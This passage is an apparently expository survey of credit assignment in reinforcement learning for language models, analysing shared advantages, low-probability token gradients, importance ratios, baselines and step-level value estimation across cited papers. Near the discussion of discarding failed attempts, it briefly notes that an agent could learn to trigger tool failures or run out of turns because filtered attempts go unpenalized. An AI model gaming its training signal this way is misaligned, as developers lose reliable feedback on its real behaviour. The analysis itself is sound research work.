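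The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) asks why the method works so well when the reward provides so little information. Pretraining gives the model a target for every token, but most of those targets have nothing to do with the task developers care about. A pass-or-fail reward gives one bit, and that bit is entirely about the task. A strong pretrained model may need only a few such bits, which would explain why scores can rise noticeably within ten updates and why the same approach can't teach a model language from scratch.

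The essay presents this as speculation. Part of its evidence is that imitating the model's own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation also has a target for every token. This comparison is confounded because imitation also discards the failures, which Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments suggest are useful. Although the bit may carry only information about the task, the update spreads it over thousands of tokens, most of which did not decide the outcome. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that the signal may have high variance.

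### Does a score for the whole response suffice?

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for the shared advantage. It shows that treating every token before the last as having a reward of zero does not bias the gradient, although critics often object that this seems absurd when a reader can tell partway through that a response is going well. If each token has a true reward that nobody can observe, and the response's score is the sum of these hidden rewards, the gradient computed from the score alone is still right on average.

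The proof uses the same cancellation as before. At position $t$, the response's score is the sum of the hidden rewards of the earlier tokens and those from token $t$ onward. The earlier rewards are already fixed, so they act as a baseline. The remaining rewards add up to the quantity a program would use if it could see every hidden reward. He et al. apply the result to RLOO, ReMax and GRPO, though for GRPO it covers only the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

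Developers can therefore add scores for good intermediate steps to the final reward and train on the single total. Crediting each score only to the step that produced it and the steps before it would give the same average gradient with less noise.

The word "need" in the title is too strong, because the theorem proves only that the estimate is right on average, not how many attempts the average takes. He and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that good and bad partial solutions call for very different baselines. They expect PPO, or a method of their own that samples extra continuations, to give smoother gradients on reasoning tasks if the critic or the sampling is good enough.

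Theorists disagree about how many attempts it takes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from labels on every step, up to factors polynomial in the horizon. They conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. The proof requires good coverage, meaning that the situations a better policy would reach must appear often enough in the training data.

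*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) drops that condition and reaches a much more pessimistic result, since the coverage requirement can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In its model, each later step shrinks the detectable difference between a good and a bad early step by some factor, so the evidence in the final outcome fades exponentially. In one example, a production line has 50 stages, each of which keeps 85% of the signal. Tests on 10,000 finished items can then reveal the quality of roughly the last 47 stages. By the same formula, ten times as many tests would reach only 14 stages further back.

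The two results are compatible because a polynomial factor can still be too large to be practical. A factor of $T$ alone means 5,000 times as many attempts for a response of 5,000 tokens. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives smaller figures for the related task of training a verifier to judge reasoning. For that task, learning from final answers takes about 6.7 times as many examples as learning from step labels when chains have 20 steps, and 21.7 times as many when they have 100.

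The signal that fades in Emadi's result is the difference in success rate between attempts with a good early step and attempts with a bad one. That difference is also what the step is worth to the current policy, so if it is too small to detect, the policy loses little reward by not learning the step. It may lose more later, since an early step can become more important as the policy gets better at everything that follows. In the meantime, the outcomes give almost no reliable pressure to correct the step, and a model could keep poor reasoning that rarely leads to a wrong answer.

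### What finite training leaves behind

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an essay with an experiment, proposes that training reinforces whatever text tended to appear in successful attempts, whether or not the text caused the success. It suggests that some of this text then remains in the model's reasoning, like a vestigial organ.

The experiment used a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues had trained to approve or reject loan applications, with rewards for following a hidden rule, such as approving applicants who mention being Canadian. The model followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote its reasoning first. When Arditi forced it to answer at once, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that did not ask for reasoning. The essay concludes that most of the reasoning no longer contributed to the decisions, and attributes the drop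 to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, but random guessing could score around 50%. Relative to that baseline, removing the reasoning eliminated between a third and a half of the model's ability to follow the rule, and the test doesn't show how much of that loss was due to the format.

The identity also shows that a true vestige can persist without shared credit. Suppose that mentioning the applicant's nationality once helped the model decide correctly, but the model later learned to decide correctly without it. The mention no longer affects the chance of success, so its contribution is zero. Even perfect credit for each step would give it a weight of zero and leave it in place, because the reward does not penalize useless text. A commenter suggested that a penalty on length would mostly eliminate such text, and the essay's author agreed that it probably would.

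Shared credit affects even useless tokens, because their weight in an actual batch is almost never zero. Updates make a useless token more likely after successful attempts and less likely after failed ones, and these changes cancel only over many attempts. Useless phrases could therefore become more or less common by chance. They could also spread because they share parameters with a helpful decision, so reinforcing the decision makes the phrase more likely too. Both mechanisms follow from how the updates work, but neither the essay nor its experiment measures how large their effects are.

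The essay also reports a pattern from Arditi and colleagues' earlier work that supports its main idea more directly. They tried many different hidden rules and found that the model tended to mention the relevant fact more often after training if using it had correlated with correct answers beforehand, and less often if using it had correlated with wrong answers. For example, under a rule of approving only applicants with negative net income, talking about income would have led the untrained model to the wrong decision. Training does seem to follow these correlations. But in this example, talking about income probably helped cause the wrong decisions, so it was correct to discourage it, and the example provides little evidence about text that merely happens to be present.

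*Backtracking is Decorative* gives stronger evidence that some reasoning does not improve accuracy. Models trained by reinforcement learning often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Actually" and try another approach. Suppressing the internal signal behind these interruptions cut their number by about half without changing accuracy, across several model families and on both mathematical and other problems. This shows that many of the interruptions were unnecessary, though the remaining half may have included the useful ones. It does not show where the behavior came from.

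In a 2025 paper, Jose reported that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was often illegible, which some readers took as a sign that outcome rewards make a model's language harder to read. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment with a different company running the model. On 100 difficult science questions, with three attempts at each, the average illegibility score fell from 4.31 to 2.28, and the share of attempts that scored 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.5%. The model also answered more questions correctly, so the original company had probably been running it badly. Jose then accepted that some claims in the 2025 paper lacked good evidence.

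OpenAI's o3, by contrast, did produce strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter in *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* argues that o3 drifted into this because nothing in training rewarded it for sticking to ordinary prose. Noise from shared credit could cause such drift, but this is still a guess. To establish it, somebody would have to train two copies of a model on the same rewards, change only how they assign credit, and count the useless or garbled steps in each, which none of these experiments did.

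### Outcome rewards can also improve the reasoning

There is evidence in the other direction as well. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, start from one assumption, which is that correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be these two success rates, and let $q$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning. In a large group, the average reward is $q\alpha+(1-q)\beta$. Without GRPO's division, the expected advantages are then

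$$\text{correct: }(1-q)(\alpha-\beta),\qquad \text{flawed: }-q(\alpha-\beta).$$

If 30% of attempts use correct reasoning and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest use flawed reasoning and succeed 30% of the time, correct reasoning has an average advantage of +0.42 and flawed reasoning has −0.18. Training therefore favors correct reasoning on average, even though the reward depends only on the answer. Individual updates can still reinforce flawed reasoning, because it produces 44% of the right answers here, and each of those attempts gets an advantage of +0.52.

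Wen and colleagues then tested whether trained models reason better. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, giving each up to 1,024 attempts at problems from the AIME competitions. When only the final answer had to be correct, the original model caught up after enough attempts. When the reasoning also had to be correct, as judged by another language model over several checks, the DAPO-trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems, which the original model could already solve in a few tries, and it had no advantage on a set with many physics questions. The judge can make mistakes, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its hardest cases by hand.

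They also repeated the training to see when the improvement appeared. The share of correct answers reached by correct reasoning rose slowly from the first few updates onward. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still came from flawed reasoning.

The formula suggests why those flaws persist. On a question the model has nearly mastered, flawed reasoning gets the right answer almost as often as correct reasoning, so $\alpha-\beta$ is close to zero and training barely favors correct reasoning. If every attempt in a group succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. Crediting each step by its effect on the final answer would not change this, because a flaw that never prevents a right answer does not change the reward.

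## Why can one bad token or step dominate what a whole episode teaches?

A single mistake can make an otherwise sound attempt fail, and the resulting reward then sets the advantage of every token in it. One token can also supply most of the gradient, or change an importance ratio that is applied to the whole trajectory. These effects have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

### One mistake in a hundred steps

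Suppose a task has 100 steps, the model gets each one right with probability 0.99, and an attempt succeeds only if every step is right. The success rate is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. A failed attempt contains 1.6 wrong steps on average and about 98 right ones. With an accurate baseline of 0.37, all of these steps, right and wrong, get the same weight of −0.37.

Right steps also appear in every success, where they get +0.63, so their average weight is slightly positive. Getting the first step right raises the chance of success from 0.3660 to 0.3697, which gives it an expected advantage of 0.0037. Its actual weight varies between attempts with a standard deviation of about 0.48, so it takes about 17,000 attempts containing that step for the standard error to shrink to the size of the expected advantage. A wrong first step is much easier to recognize because it gets −0.37 every time.

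The model can learn faster than the figure of 17,000 suggests, because it learns mostly from its mistakes. If one parameter controls whether the model gets a particular step right, the score is 0.01 after the right choice and −0.99 after the wrong one. About 99% of the expected update to that parameter comes from the 1% of attempts in which the model gets the step wrong. The expected update reaches one standard error after about 100 attempts, which is about as many as it takes for the mistake to happen once.

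In a real network, however, steps share parameters, so the correct steps can cancel the wrong step's effect on the update. In the extreme case, a single parameter governs accuracy on all 100 steps. In an attempt with exactly one mistake, the mistake then contributes −0.99 to the total score and the 99 correct steps contribute 0.01 each. These sum to zero, so the attempt doesn't change the parameter, whatever its reward. About 58% of failed attempts in this example have exactly one mistake. If each step had its own parameter, those attempts would still make the mistake less likely.

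### Repaired mistakes and partial credit

A mistake matters less if the model can repair it. If the model in the example fixes 80% of its errors, the success rate rises to 82%, and a wrong first step lowers the chance of success by 16 percentage points instead of 37. Models can learn to repair mistakes. During training on AppWorld, Chen and colleagues' agent became about three times less likely to give up after a failed call to an app.

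Repaired mistakes create the opposite problem, because the update rewards them when the attempt succeeds. In the example, the average success contains 0.8 mistakes, and each gets the same positive weight as the right steps around it. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, call this positive-credit contamination. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in attempts with a positive advantage while training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Over the first 50 updates, the marked passages in the attempts they analyzed at each checkpoint contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens, and they did not disappear as training went on. Each success that contains a repaired mistake reinforces it, but the mistake's average weight is still negative, so enough attempts would correct this.

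Partial credit also reduces the effect of one mistake. If the reward is the fraction of 100 steps that are correct, a single error lowers it by 0.01 instead of removing all of it. The table gives the number of attempts needed for a correct step's expected advantage to equal one standard error.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all 100 are right | Attempts needed, all-or-nothing reward | Attempts needed, partial credit |
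|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 90% | 104,000 | 99,000 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 17,000 | 9,800 |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 64,000 | 1,900 |

Partial credit helps most on tasks the model almost never completes, and hardly at all on tasks it usually completes. It requires a scorer that can check parts of the result, as AppWorld's unit tests do. Those parts must also be worth rewarding, because an agent can pass several tests by a route that could never pass them all.

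Sharing one advantage across all the steps of an attempt hurts learning even when the attempt can earn partial credit. Lou and colleagues simulated attempts made up of independent steps, each with 100,000 possible actions, only a few of which earned a reward. The reward for an attempt was the sum over its steps. Crediting each step with its own reward worked better than a shared advantage in every setting, and its lead grew as attempts became longer, good actions became rarer and groups became smaller. The true reward of each step isn't available when training on real text, so this experiment measures how much sharing credit hurts learning, not how much a practical method could recover.

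### Why unlikely tokens have large gradients

So far every token has had the same weight, but the weight multiplies a score, and scores differ enormously in size. A language model first gives each token in its vocabulary a raw number, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If the model chooses token $y$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits is $1-\pi(y)$ for that token and $-\pi(v)$ for every other token $v$. The squared length of this vector is

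$$1-2\pi(y)+\sum_v \pi(v)^2 .$$

Suppose the model has two options, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The formula gives the squared length of the log-probability gradient as 0.0002 if the model picks the likely option and 1.96 if it picks the unlikely one, about 9,800 times as much. The unlikely token needs this large gradient for the estimate to be unbiased. The model picks it once for every 99 times it picks the other, so its gradient must be 99 times as long for the gradients to average zero. But in a small batch, it may appear only once, in an episode that succeeded by luck, with no other samples to offset its gradient.

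Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, proved that the size of the gradient at any layer, not just at the logits, lies between two multiples of $1-\pi(y)$, provided that no layer stretches or shrinks signals beyond fixed limits. Over many layers the two multiples could be far apart, so the proof alone does not show that the gradient is close to proportional to $1-\pi(y)$. But when they measured the gradient over all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it was roughly proportional.

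Yang and colleagues then tested how much unlikely tokens affect the rest, using a model that was learning to solve Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some islanders always lie and the others always tell the truth. When they updated the model using only tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more than when they updated it using only those likely tokens. In an ordinary update, slightly fewer than half of the likely tokens with a positive advantage became more probable.

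Yang and colleagues count the other half as moving in the wrong direction. This overstates the harm, because a positive shared advantage is very weak evidence that a particular token should have become more likely. But the interference is well established, and what an update does to most of the text depends heavily on a few unlikely choices.

One of their remedies, Advantage Reweighting, multiplies each advantage by $\alpha\pi(y)+(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.3$, a very unlikely token keeps about 70% of its weight and a near-certain one keeps nearly all of it. The other, Lopti, updates the model on tokens with probabilities below 0.5 first and then on the rest, so that the second update can correct damage from the first. When the order was reversed, training did worse than plain GRPO and eventually collapsed. On the puzzles, the two methods improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance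 by 36% and 39% relative to GRPO. The gains on mathematics were much smaller, averaging between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points. A poor choice of $\alpha$ could also make reweighting worse than GRPO.

Reweighting biases the gradient as well. A baseline is harmless because the scores at each position average zero, and they no longer do so once their weights depend on which token the model chose. The average becomes

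$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big[\alpha\pi(a)+1-\alpha\big]\,\nabla\log\pi(a)=\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)^2 ,$$

which points towards a more concentrated distribution. When an attempt is going better than the baseline, reweighting therefore makes the model more certain of whatever it already tends to do, and when an attempt is going worse, it makes the model less certain. This may be useful, but it is a change to the objective and not only a reduction in noise.

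### Which unlikely tokens are mistakes?

An unlikely token can be a mistake or a useful discovery. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, try to tell the two apart using the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is zero when the model is certain and grows as it spreads its probability over more options. If the entropy is high, an unlikely token may be one of many reasonable choices. If it is low, the model strongly favored another token and random sampling happened to pick this one, so it is probably a mistake.

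STAPO filters tokens only in successful attempts. Of the tokens with probabilities below 0.002, it excludes the lowest-entropy three quarters from the update. After an initial period, the filter usually removed less than 0.01% of all tokens. STAPO was compared with JustRL, a recipe with nearly the same objective but no such filter, using average scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | JustRL, full sampling | STAPO, full sampling | JustRL, restricted sampling | STAPO, restricted sampling |
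|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.1 | 36.9 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.7 | 61.0 | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.7 | 67.8 | 66.7 | 67.8 |

Full sampling draws from the model's whole probability distribution, as in training, while restricted sampling favors likely tokens and excludes the least likely ones. At 14 billion parameters, STAPO's lead shrinks from 12 points to 1 when sampling is restricted. This suggests that much of its benefit comes from stopping the model from producing stray tokens, and that a user could get most of that benefit just by changing the sampling settings. At 8 billion parameters, a lead of almost 4 points remains with restricted sampling, so the filter probably improves the reasoning too.

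Liu, He and colleagues also argue that tokens with both low probability and low entropy have especially large gradients. The formula gives only limited support for this. A token with probability 0.01 has a squared gradient of 1.96 if a single alternative has probability 0.99, and 0.99 if there are 99 equally unlikely alternatives. Low entropy therefore at most doubles the squared gradient, so the case for the filter depends mainly on the claim that these tokens tend to be errors.

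Their other experiments support that claim. When they removed every unlikely token from the successful attempts, the model's entropy collapsed, it stopped exploring, and its performance fell. Removing the high-entropy ones was also clearly harmful. However, tokens that the filter catches are not reinforced in successful attempts but are still penalized in failed ones, so a model that is confidently wrong has little chance to learn a rare correction.

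### The objection that uncertain tokens carry the learning

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that training mainly on text the model finds predictable works poorly, even though unlikely tokens can cause so much trouble. They measured entropy at a million positions in a Qwen3 model's answers to competition problems. At half of the positions it was below 0.01, so the model was almost certain what came next. High entropy was common at words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", where the reasoning could go in several directions. They call these forking tokens.

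They then trained models on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on every token, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 66.6% to 70.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 61.4% to 64.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model. It barely changed the score of the 8-billion-parameter model, which did much worse when trained on only the other 80% of tokens.

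The gradient formula helps explain this. The squared gradient at a position, averaged over the model's own choices, is $1-\sum_v\pi(v)^2$. This is about 0.02 for two options with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.9 for ten equally likely options. Predictable positions therefore contribute little gradient on average, and much of it comes from the rare cases where the model samples an unlikely token.

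Wang and colleagues' result is also compatible with STAPO, which removes unlikely tokens only where the model was confident. Ignoring low-entropy positions, as Wang and colleagues do, leaves the scores at the remaining positions with an average of zero, because a position's entropy does not depend on which token the model then chose. STAPO and Advantage Reweighting lose that property because they depend on the chosen token.

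Wang and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' finding that GRPO did significantly worse when they excluded high-probability tokens. Part of the explanation may be that excluding these tokens also removes the favored option at a fork, so the model learns only from its less likely choices.

Lou and colleagues compared several of these methods with their own, TACO, running each three times under the same setup. TACO flags a token if its probability is less than a hundredth of $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy, so the threshold depends on how certain the model was. It then reduces the token's positive credit by up to 90%. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

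| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.6 | 40.6 | 44.1 |
| Only the 20% highest-entropy tokens | 28.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Advantage Reweighting | 29.6 | 41.7 | 44.3 |
| STAPO | 29.3 | 41.6 | 44.9 |
| TACO | 31.8 | 43.8 | 46.3 |

The earlier methods gain at most 1.1 points over GRPO here. That is similar to Advantage Reweighting's original gains on mathematics, but STAPO led GRPO by 5.7 points in its own tests of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, even with restricted sampling. TACO gains 2 to 3 points. Its settings were tuned on the smallest model, while the other methods used the settings from their original papers, but every combination tried during tuning scored at least 30.7, still above the other methods. Reducing the credit of the same number of randomly chosen tokens gave 27.0, so the choice of tokens matters. Setting the credit of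 the flagged tokens to zero gave 29.1, which suggests that some of them were worth learning.

All of these methods use a token's low probability under the model as a sign of error. They can catch a stray word in another language, but not an algebra mistake to which the model assigns high probability. In the hundred-step example, that kind of mistake determines the reward.

### One importance ratio for the whole trajectory

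When a program reuses old attempts with a single importance ratio for the whole trajectory, that ratio is the product of every token's ratio, so any one token can change it.

Suppose one token in a successful attempt of 5,000 tokens had probability 0.001 when the model wrote it and now has probability 0.0013, while the other tokens' probabilities are unchanged. The ratio for the whole attempt is then 1.3. With the usual limit of 1.2, clipping removes the entire attempt from the update, including the 4,999 tokens whose probabilities have not changed. Chen and colleagues point out that with one ratio per token, the change affects only that token's gradient.

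The effect can be worse in a failed attempt, because clipping does not limit a high ratio when the advantage is negative. If a token's probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.001, the update penalizes every token in the attempt ten times as heavily. Only unlikely tokens can do this, because a probability that is already high cannot rise by such a large factor.

Per-token ratios avoid the problem at the price of an approximation. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the token-level objective as a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one. If every ratio is close to 1, then

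$$\prod_t\rho_t\approx 1+\sum_t(\rho_t-1),$$

and the gradient of the right-hand side is $\sum_t\rho_t g_t$, in which each score has only its own ratio. The approximation gets worse as small changes accumulate. In the earlier example of 5,000 tokens that each become 0.01% more likely, the sum gives 1.5 where the exact ratio is 1.65.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a middle way, GSPO, which keeps one ratio per response but takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

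$$s=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\Big)^{1/T}.$$

Doubling one token's probability now raises the ratio of a 5,000-token response by only 0.014%, so a single token can no longer stop the update. All the tokens in a response share the same ratio, which removes the uneven weights that the paper describes as a source of instability in GRPO. The method's gradient also contains a factor of $1/T$, which gives it the same length bias as the original GRPO.

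*HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating a whole reasoning trace as one unit, without distinguishing its parts. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that GSPO also cannot reduce the weight of a few outlying tokens while keeping the informative ones. The paper's method replaces the hard limit with a gate that gradually reduces each token's weight as the ratio moves away from 1. In its experiments, training with this gate remained stable, while GSPO and a version of GRPO both collapsed early. All of these ratios determine only how strongly an old attempt counts, and they don't identify which tokens caused the reward.

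### A baseline that follows the accumulated gradient

Training can also collapse when every update uses new attempts, so stale data cannot be the only cause. Li and colleagues saw this in their experiments with the Optimal Token Baseline, where they used each batch for a single update. Some models reasoned in text alone, while others could write and run Python code for up to five turns. With the code tool, all but one of the competing methods collapsed within about 100 updates. Small differences between the generating and training programs also grew as training became unstable. Correcting for these differences with importance weights helped the text-only models but not the ones that ran code.

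Li and colleagues' baseline applies the idea behind the variance-minimizing constant at every position. For attempt $i$, they add up the squared gradient sizes of its tokens so far:

$$W_{i,t}=\sum_{j\le t}\Big(1-2\pi(y_{i,j})+\sum_v\pi_{i,j}(v)^2\Big).$$

They call this quantity the realized energy. With a single reward at the end, the baseline at position $t$ is

$$b_t=\frac{\sum_i W_{i,t}\,R_i}{\sum_i W_{i,t}} .$$

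Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. If they all have the same energy after 100 tokens, the baseline is the ordinary mean, 0.25. If the successful attempt contains many unlikely tokens by token 500, and its energy is 90 while each failure's is 30, the baseline rises to 0.5. The successful attempt's advantage then falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so its unlikely tokens have less influence. If one of the failures has an energy of 90 instead, the baseline falls to 0.17, and that failure's penalty shrinks from 0.25 to 0.17.

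A single token can shift these weights early in a response. An unlikely token adds almost 2 to the energy, as much as thousands of near-certain ones. The baseline then moves towards that attempt's reward for the rest of the response, though the effect fades as other tokens add to the energy.

The next table gives the highest score each method reached during training, in percent. The models without tools started from Qwen3-8B, and those with Python started from Qwen2.5-7B.

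| Baseline or method | AIME 2025, no tools | AIME 2024, no tools | AIME 2025, Python | AIME 2024, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 24.4 | 29.0 | 20.1 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | 25.3 | 31.4 | 18.5 | 27.6 |
| Weighted by length (OPO) | 27.3 | 35.3 | 20.8 | 29.9 |
| Weighted by each attempt's total energy | 30.1 | 33.1 | 21.2 | 30.6 |
| SimpleTIR | not applicable | not applicable | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 30.3 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 41.5 |

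Because most of the other runs collapsed, these scores reflect how long each run stayed stable as well as how much it learned from each update. The new baseline beats the group-average methods most clearly on the tool-using tasks, where attempts differ most in length. Groups of 4 could match groups of 32 both with and without Python. Li and colleagues also found that longer attempts in a group could have less energy than shorter ones, which contradicts the assumption behind OPO's length weighting.

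The baseline is unbiased when computed from the policy's exact expectations, because it then depends only on the prompt and the position. In practice it is estimated from the group, which includes the attempt being evaluated. Li and colleagues describe the resulting bias as negligible, of order $1/K$, and compare it to the bias of a group mean. But the bias of a group mean only rescales the gradient. Here, as with OPO, the bias can also change the gradient's direction, because an attempt's weight depends on the token being evaluated. The bias is largest in small groups, which are the method's main attraction, and leaving each attempt out of its own baseline would remove it.

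The program also averages only over attempts that are still running at position $t$. Once the others have ended, the longest attempt is its own baseline and its advantage is zero, so the rest of that attempt has no effect on the update. The advantage is also zero when all the attempts still running have the same reward. This may contribute to the stability, since it keeps the last part of many long failures from affecting the update.

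Calling the baseline "optimal" also depends on approximations. The exact solution involves products of scores at different positions, which take too much computation. Li and colleagues assume that these scores point in similar directions, and replace the products with the accumulated energy. But the scores at two different positions have an average product of exactly zero, so they cannot be aligned in general. The method also assumes that attempts at the same prompt will have similar energy from position $t$ onward, although the paper's own measurements show attempts repeatedly overtaking one another. Even under that assumption, the best baseline is a blend of the weighted average and the plain mean, but the method uses only the weighted average. Finally, the method calculates energy from the logits instead of the parameters. The two energies are nearly proportional for the network's last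 layer, but the method has to assume this for the other layers.

These gaps weaken the derivation more than the results. A version that weights each attempt by its current token alone needs fewer assumptions but did consistently worse. The Optimal Token Baseline is best understood as a well-motivated rule that prevented collapse in the cases tested.

### Discarding broken and overlong attempts

A blunter remedy is to exclude some failures from the update. *Search More, Think Less* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) trains a web research agent with a modified version of RLOO. A language model judges each final answer, and the reward is 1 or 0. Before computing advantages, the program discards failed attempts in which the environment broke down, for instance through a timeout or server error, and those that became too long or reached the turn limit. The stated reason is to prevent the agent from learning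 false lessons from an unstable environment. A badly formatted tool call, by contrast, ends the attempt at once with a reward of 0, and that failure stays in the update.

Discarding attempts because of server errors is reasonable if the errors are random, since keeping those attempts would penalize every good step that came before the error. But an agent can influence how often its tools fail, for example by sending many requests at once or opening enormous pages. If the program discards those attempts too, nothing discourages the behavior that caused the failures.

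Removing overlong failures is riskier, because length depends directly on what the agent does. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, two give wrong answers and four run out of turns. With all eight in the group, each success has an advantage of 0.86 and each failure −0.29. Without the four overlong attempts, the values are 0.67 and −0.67. Removing them therefore more than doubles the penalty for a wrong answer and eliminates the penalty for running out of turns.

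Filtering out unfinished attempts can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose the agent uses a direct strategy and a wandering strategy equally often. The direct strategy answers correctly 40% of the time and wrongly 60% of the time. The wandering strategy answers correctly 10% of the time, answers wrongly 5% of the time, and otherwise runs out of turns. The average reward among finished attempts is 0.43. If discarded attempts count as zero, the average advantage is −0.03 for the direct strategy and +0.03 for the wandering one. Training therefore favors the wandering strategy, even though it solves a quarter as many tasks, because the filter replaces the success rate among all attempts with the success rate among finished ones.

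Real agents need not behave this way, since long attempts may fail for reasons that have little to do with strategy, and a tight limit can cut off good work. Filtering also does not reliably prevent collapse. In Li and colleagues' comparison, SimpleTIR, which discards invalid attempts, lasted longer than the other baselines but eventually collapsed. A safer rule would discard attempts only for causes outside the agent's control, whether or not they succeeded, and count running out of turns as a failure.

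## Can steps be credited separately without a critic?

Filtering changes which attempts the model learns from, but all steps in each remaining attempt still share one advantage. Crediting steps separately requires an estimate of how much each step changed the chance of success, $V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)$. This difference is also a far less noisy weight than the shared advantage. A critic predicts the values $V$. Without one, a program can estimate them from extra samples or from other attempts that passed through the same situation, or it can use another sign of progress instead.

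### Finishing the attempt again from each step

A language model is easy to restart partway through a text because it can continue from the prompt and the first few steps. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) uses such restarts to estimate values. It splits a solution into steps at line breaks and punctuation, samples nine continuations from each boundary, and takes the share that reach the right answer as the value at that point. If three of nine continuations succeed from the start of a step and seven of nine from its end, the step's advantage is 4/9, even if the original attempt goes on to fail. The model does not train on the continuations.

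The raw estimate is unbiased even with one continuation per boundary, because the average after the step is correct in expectation and the average before it does not depend on the step. VinePPO then normalizes the advantages over the batch and makes two passes through it with clipped updates, so the complete algorithm is only approximately unbiased. The same would be true of PPO even with perfect value estimates.

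Estimates from nine continuations are still noisy. If the true value is 0.5 both before and after a step, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.24. In one of the paper's examples, which adds two fractions, one step gets −0.3 and the next gets +0.4, although neither is a mistake or an insight. Sampling error may explain this, since underestimating the value between two steps makes the first look harmful and the second look useful.

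Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models. Every method trained on 64 attempts per question, but that total excluded VinePPO's continuations, so VinePPO generated much more text than RLOO to achieve its lead. Each update took VinePPO 380 seconds and PPO 80 with the smaller model, and 583 and 312 seconds with the larger one. But VinePPO needed far fewer updates, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger.

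They also tested whether PPO's critic could identify the best next step. They sampled five possible next steps from the same partial solution, measured the value after each with 256 continuations, and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than guessing, which would be right one time in five, whereas VinePPO's estimates picked the best step with high accuracy. Some of the five steps probably had almost equal values, because most steps barely change the chance of success, but those near-ties were present for both methods.

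This critic scored well on the usual measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in the true values. A critic could do that by recognizing which problems are easy, without being able to compare two possible next steps on the same problem. The test covered one way of training a critic, on responses of at most 1,024 tokens, so critics trained at larger scale might rank steps better.

### What branching costs

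Suppose a task has 20 steps of equal length, and the program samples nine continuations after each of the first 19. A continuation that starts after step $k$ has $20-k$ steps left to write, so the total is

$$9\sum_{k=1}^{19}(20-k)=9\times190=1{,}710\ \text{steps},$$

or about 86 complete trajectories for each original one. A group of eight attempts then needs as much extra text as 684 ordinary attempts. With $K$ continuations and $T$ steps the cost is $K(T-1)/2$ trajectories, so it keeps growing with the length of the task. At 100 steps it is about 446.

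Branching at every step uses generated text less efficiently than sampling more complete attempts. If the success rate is one half and the outcome becomes clearer at a steady rate, nine continuations per boundary reduce the mean squared weight from 0.25 to about 0.04, a sixfold improvement. The same amount of text would provide 86 more complete attempts. Training on those, with one advantage shared by all the steps in each attempt, would reduce the variance of the update by a factor of 87.

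Generating the continuations can still be worth the time it takes. The model can generate them quickly in large batches, and the slower gradient computation is needed only for the original attempts. This helps explain why VinePPO's updates took only 1.9 and 4.8 times as long as PPO's.

Restarting is harder when the model uses tools. A program can save and restore a simulator's state, but it cannot unsend an email or return a live website to an earlier state. If the restored situation differs from the original, the continuations measure the value of the wrong situation, so the estimate is biased.

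### Testing one suspect segment

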